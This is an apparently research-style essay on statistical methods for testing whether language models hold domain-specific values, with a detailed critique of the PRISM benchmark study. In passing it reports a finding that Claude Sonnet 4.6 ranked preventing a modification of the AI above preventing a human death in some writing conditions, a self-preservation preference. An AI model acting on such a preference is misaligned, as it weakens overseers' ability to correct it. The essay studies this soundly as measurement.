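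An Alignment Forum post by a researcher named Tim applies held-out testing to value rankings. It uses 43,960 questions from the dataset behind *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, each of which sets two of 3,302 values against each other. Because many of these questions deliberately favour one value, the ranking includes a term for leading questions. A ranking model of this kind, known as a Bradley-Terry model, can take the form

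$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma z$$

where $\theta_i$ is the strength of value $i$, $z$ is 1 if the question leans towards $i$, −1 if it leans towards $j$ and 0 if it is neutral, and $\gamma$ is the effect of the lean. This correction works only if the lean varies within each domain. If every medical question favours safety and every workplace question favours privacy, the data can't separate the lean from a domain effect.

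Tim fitted the ranking to a random 90% of the questions, predicted the winner in the other 10%, and repeated this 50 times for each language model. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy can be low even for a language model with stable values, because nobody can reliably predict contests between nearly equal values. The ranking also has little data on each value, with an average of about 27 questions.

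The post warns that a Bradley-Terry model assumes preferences don't depend on context, an assumption that a domain effect would violate. Researchers can test this assumption by comparing a single set of strengths for all domains with a separate set for each. If the separate sets don't predict answers to new medical scenarios better than the single set does, the data give no reason to believe that the language model's values are different in medicine.

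## Judging a published claim of domain-specific values

Readers of a published study can rarely refit its model, but they can check its design and reporting. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong. A bad answer to the first is enough to reject the claim, and bad answers to the others narrow it.

1. Did every domain get the same question wordings? If each domain had its own, no analysis can separate wording from domain.
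2. Did the model see each scenario in both option orders? Balancing the order only across the whole set can leave it uneven within a domain.
3. How many independent scenarios does each domain have, and do their stakes match? Thousands of calls on five stories are still five stories.
4. Does the effect appear in more than one response format?
5. Do the margins of error include the variation between scenarios and between wordings?
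6. Does the effect survive the removal of any one scenario set or wording? Chetvergov and colleagues, for example, reported an effect as general only if it kept its direction whichever of their four scenario collections they left out.

### How the PRISM study measured values

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Seulki Lee, AI Integrity Organization, Geneva, April 2026) makes strong claims about domains and gives enough detail to check many of them. Lee used PRISM, a forced-choice benchmark, to rank Schwartz's ten values for eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast.

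The ten values form 45 pairs. Lee set each pair in seven professional domains, at three levels of severity and with three deadlines, which makes 2,835 conditions. Each model answered five variants of each condition at a temperature of zero, which makes 14,175 questions about values per model. The study's 366,120 answers also include responses to questions about which evidence and sources a model trusts.

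The prompts name the domain, the two values, the severity and the deadline. The model writes its own dilemma to fit, then chooses option A or B, each of which stands for one of the values. Lee wanted to avoid human-written stories that might accidentally favour one side.

Every domain gets the same template, which rules out the most damaging fault, but with only one template, readers can't tell whether another would produce the same differences between domains. Lee balanced option order across the whole set of questions instead of showing each dilemma in both orders, and every answer is a forced choice. Each value appears in 405 questions per domain, which looks ample, but each model wrote all of its own dilemmas, so no two models answered the same ones.

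The margins of error are also too narrow for a claim about domains. Lee reports 95% intervals of about ±0.5 to ±1.5 points for the top-ranked values, which is roughly what the standard formula gives for independent answers. But the five variants of a condition usually get the same answer, so they provide less information than five unrelated questions. If they always agreed, the correct interval would be $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as wide.

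A companion paper, *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (Lee, 2026), allows a partial check on whether the results hold when the scenarios change. It tested seven models, six of which are also in the main study, using 15 severity levels and four deadlines. All six had the same top value in both papers, and its win rate differed by less than two percentage points. The results for "Power" were less stable. Every model ranked it ninth or tenth in the companion paper, but Grok ranked it fifth in the main study. According to the companion paper, GPT-5 Nano has no temperature setting, although the main study lists every model at zero.

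### Security in defence and Hedonism in healthcare

Lee's most prominent finding about domains is that Security "surged" to first place in defence scenarios for six of the eight models.

| Model | Top value, all domains | Security, all domains | Security, defence | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Universalism | 88.7% | 97.8% | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Lite | Security | 89.8% | 98.0% | 8.2 |
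| DeepSeek V3.2 | Universalism | 89.5% | 96.3% | 6.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Universalism | 86.0% | 92.8% | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Universalism | 77.7% | 84.4% | 6.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Security | 88.9% | 95.1% | 6.2 |
| Mimo V2 Flash | Security | 89.7% | 95.8% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Security | 97.0% | 99.8% | 2.8 |

Four of the six models already ranked Security first overall, so only Qwen and DeepSeek changed their top value in defence. The rises in Security are also modest, at about 3 to 11 points above the other six domains. These gaps are only a sixth larger than those measured against the figures for all domains, which include defence itself.

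Still, all eight models moved in the same direction, and percentage points understate changes near the top of the scale. GPT-5 Nano's 99.8% is 404 of 405 answers, so it could hardly have risen further. The data support the claim that these models, given this template, choose the option called Security more often in defence than elsewhere. They leave open whether the models would weigh the same conflict differently in a defence setting.

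The largest shift in healthcare was in Claude Haiku's win rate for Hedonism, which rose 21.2 points, from 28.2% overall to 49.4%. Lee suggests that healthcare makes quality of life a legitimate consideration. That may be right, but Hedonism could also mean different things in different domains. A model asked to write a dilemma about pleasure might write about pain relief or a dying patient's last wishes for medicine, and about an expensive party for business. A model that always favoured pain relief over parties would then show a large domain effect for Hedonism without changing its priorities.

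Haiku is also the only model for which Lee gives all ten healthcare rates. Of those ten, Hedonism's rate shifts the most, and a reader can't tell how typical that shift is.

Win rates for different values also depend on one another. Every choice has one winner and one loser, so the ten rates always average 50%, apart from invalid answers. If Hedonism gains 21.2 points, the other nine values must lose about 2.4 points each on average. Some of Security's 9.3-point fall in Haiku's healthcare answers may therefore be losses to Hedonism rather than a general shift from safety towards patients' wishes. Win rates for each pair of values within healthcare would show whether this is so, but Lee reports only one rate per value.

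### Agreement between variants and over time

To measure consistency, Lee counted how often a model chose the same value in all five variants of a condition. This happened in 57.4% to 69.2% of cases, depending on the model. At least three of the five variants agreed in 100% of cases, but this would happen even if the models chose at random, because five choices between two options can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. The 100% figure therefore can't confirm that the models have genuine preferences, as Lee claims it does.

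The figures for full agreement are real evidence, since a coin would reach only 6.25%. They are also less alarming than they look. If a model gives its usual answer with probability $p$, independently each time, all five answers agree with probability

$$p^5 + (1-p)^5$$

At $p = 0.9$ this is about 59%. Models that give their usual answer about 89% to 93% of the time would be expected to produce the published range.

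Lee also repeated some questions after three to four weeks and found the same choice in 91.7% to 98.6% of cases. Lee concludes that the models are sensitive to framing and that little of the variation is due to chance. The retest figures aren't directly comparable with the full-agreement figures, because full agreement requires five answers to match and a retest requires only two. In a 4–1 split, six of the ten possible pairs of answers agree, and in a 3–2 split, four do. A model with full agreement of 57.4% therefore has pairwise agreement between 74% and 83%, and one with 69.2% has between 82% and 88%. Even 88% is below the lowest retest figure, so Lee's conclusion holds, but the gap is much smaller than it first appears.

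It is less clear what changed between the variants. In the main study, the model writes a new story for each variant. *AI Integrity* (Lee, 2026) instead defines the same score as agreement across five stakeholders' perspectives. A patient and a hospital director could reasonably favour different options, so if the variants changed the perspective, some of the disagreement wouldn't be error. If the option order also changed between variants, position bias would lower the agreement further.

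A smaller issue is how Gemma and Qwen could have been retested weeks later, when they first answered on 9 and 10 April and data collection ended on 10 April. Both consistency measures also cover only four of the seven domains. Even high retest agreement is weak evidence about the cause of a domain effect, because a model that reacts to the word "security" in March will probably react to it again in April.

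### Testing the rival explanations

That word is an obvious possible cause of Security's rise, because the domain's full name is "Defense National Security". The table gives a test for this explanation and for each of four others.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The domain and the value share a word | Call the domain "the armed forces" and describe the value without naming it. Separately, rename healthcare "hospital security" | The rise shrinks in defence, and a new one appears in healthcare |
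| Models write graver dilemmas about defence | Save the dilemmas and have people rate their stakes without knowing the models' choices | The rise disappears among dilemmas with similar stakes |
| Models write dilemmas that suit the answer they favour | Have every model answer every other model's dilemmas | The rise is larger in a model's own dilemmas |
| Option order has a stronger pull outside defence, which drags Security's rate towards 50% there | Show each saved dilemma in both orders and compare log-odds | The gap between domains closes |
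| The rise depends on this template or on forced choice | Use several wordings in every domain, and add abstention and free text | The rise appears under only some of them |

The most likely explanation seems to be that the dilemmas about defence are more serious. Lee took the useful precaution of varying the stated severity and deadline equally in every domain, but how serious a "severe" or "immediate" threat is still depends on the story the model writes. Security's win rate was 2.6 to 21.4 points higher with an immediate deadline than with a distant one, so if models write more urgent stories about defence, that could account for a rise of 3 to 11 points.

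The shared word can't explain every shift in the defence domain. Grok's win rate for Power was 42.8% overall and 65.9% in defence, a larger shift than any in the Security table, and the domain's name doesn't contain "power". But Power is the value whose rank changed between the two versions of the benchmark, so this result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on the original material because Lee has not released the scenario texts. They would have to generate new dilemmas or use fixed ones. The clinical cases of Chandak and colleagues are a good example to follow. Each option is labeled with the medical values it promotes or violates, and the researchers required that neither option be better on all the values. Their instrument is called VALUEPRISM but is unrelated to PRISM. Lee published a plan in April 2026 that included fixed scenarios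 that year and a test in early 2027 of whether PRISM profiles predict free-form answers.

### When an effect appears in only one format

Suppose a model seems to give privacy more weight in medicine than in other domains in forced choice, but not in free text. The researcher should first compare the domain effects in the two formats directly. If the effect is 0.8 log-odds in forced choice and 0.4 in free text, each with a standard error of 0.35, only the first is statistically significant. But the difference between them is 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.5, so the data don't show that the domain effect depends on format.

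Researchers disagree about what a real difference means. Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers across framings and option orders as random variation around one set of preferences. On this view, an effect found in one format partly reflects error from that format, and the best estimate is an average over many formats. Evidence for this view would be that the average stabilizes as researchers add formats, and that a single ranking with some noise predicts new answers as well as a more complicated model does.

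Averaging across answer formats can require many of them. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes that concern AI systems themselves, such as shutdown, memory and human oversight. The five formats were a forced choice, a prediction of the model's own choice, a request for an exchange rate between outcomes, and two games in which the model gives up points to avoid an outcome. Forced choices and self-predictions gave almost the same ranking (correlation 0.99), and the two games correlated at 0.86, but forced choices correlated with the games at only 0.01 and −0.29.

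Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis, including Claude Opus 4.8. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance that set one model's preferences apart from another's changed with the format. With $n$ formats and five repeats of each, the reliability of a model's distinctive profile is

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{n} + \dfrac{0.3279}{5n}}$$

The three numbers are the variance that is stable across formats, the variance that changes with the format, and the variance from noise between repeats. Five formats give a reliability of 0.35, and it takes about 38 formats to reach 0.80. Adding near-copies of existing formats wouldn't help much, because they would share their errors.

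The 87.6% leaves out preferences that all the models share. If they are included, Hung's variances imply that about 30% of the variation in a model's profile, excluding noise, holds across formats. The 30% figure is probably the better guide for a study of domains within one model. Some preferences were much more robust than others. For example, the differences between models on human oversight had a reliability of 0.89 with just the five formats.

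The assumption of a single ranking also has problems within forced choice. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models compare every pair among 50 items, using four wordings, both orders and random labels. Suppose a model usually picks $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$. If it has one ranking and the noise is independent for each item, then

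$$P_{xz} \geq \max(P_{xy}, P_{yz})$$

In nearly every case, violations of this rule were larger than chance would produce, even when the wording and option order were held fixed. A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

Chawla and colleagues see this as a sign that models hold plural preferences. But some models also needed several rankings for questions with a right answer. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of almost five to compare the populations of American cities, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one for dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill. Some of the extra rankings may therefore reflect different ways of guessing rather than values.

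Trhlik and colleagues hold that a model's preferences really differ from one use to another. They describe the shifts between writing tasks as structured, not random, because different models moved in the same direction. All five models favoured Global South countries more when writing a video script and Global North countries more when they had no writing task. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three conditions.

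Answer format can also affect the preferences people express. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes the psychological principle that the way people respond changes which features of the options they weigh most. People can therefore express different preferences over the same options when they choose directly than when they give numerical judgements. The paper's experiments with simulated respondents fit this principle but don't prove that it explains the results.

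If a preference is specific to a particular use, a hospital that wants written advice should rely on the free-text result and ignore the forced choice. Evidence for such a preference would be an effect that recurs in free text with new scenarios and wordings, and that predicts what the model does on the job. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to behaviour by making 20 models begin the task they chose. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and more capable models made fewer circular choices. But these were all forced choices, so they don't show whether the preferences would hold in another format.

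A values study could use simulated workplaces like those of Libert and colleagues, with many more scenarios, and let the model actually send or withhold the report about the driver. The researcher could then check which format's domain effect matches the model's actions. A match would still not show whether the model has different priorities in each use or is adapting to what each user probably wants to hear, an ambiguity that Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge in their own results.

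Khan and colleagues, the most sceptical, conclude that models' answers are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms" and don't reveal stable internal preferences. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country disappeared when they added a midpoint to a four-point scale, because the model then chose "No preference" for every pair among 11 countries.

This result is weaker evidence of instability than it seems. Choosing the midpoint every time is consistent, and it could reflect a stable commitment to valuing lives equally, which the model could not express on the four-point scale. Khan and colleagues also accept that preferences may be stable in narrow cases. Their view would be better supported if a domain effect changed direction unpredictably with new scenarios even within one format, stayed the same when the stakes changed, and predicted nothing about the model's behaviour.

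*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes preferences that people build on the spot by weighing relevant considerations from answers they give without having any attitude, and from reactions to surface features such as option order. A preference built on the spot can depend on the format and still respond to reasons. Suppose a model favours keeping the driver's secret in medicine only under forced choice, but becomes less likely to keep it as another blackout becomes more probable, and responds to risk in the same way in the infected cook story and other new ones. That model has some attitude, even though the domain effect depends on the format.
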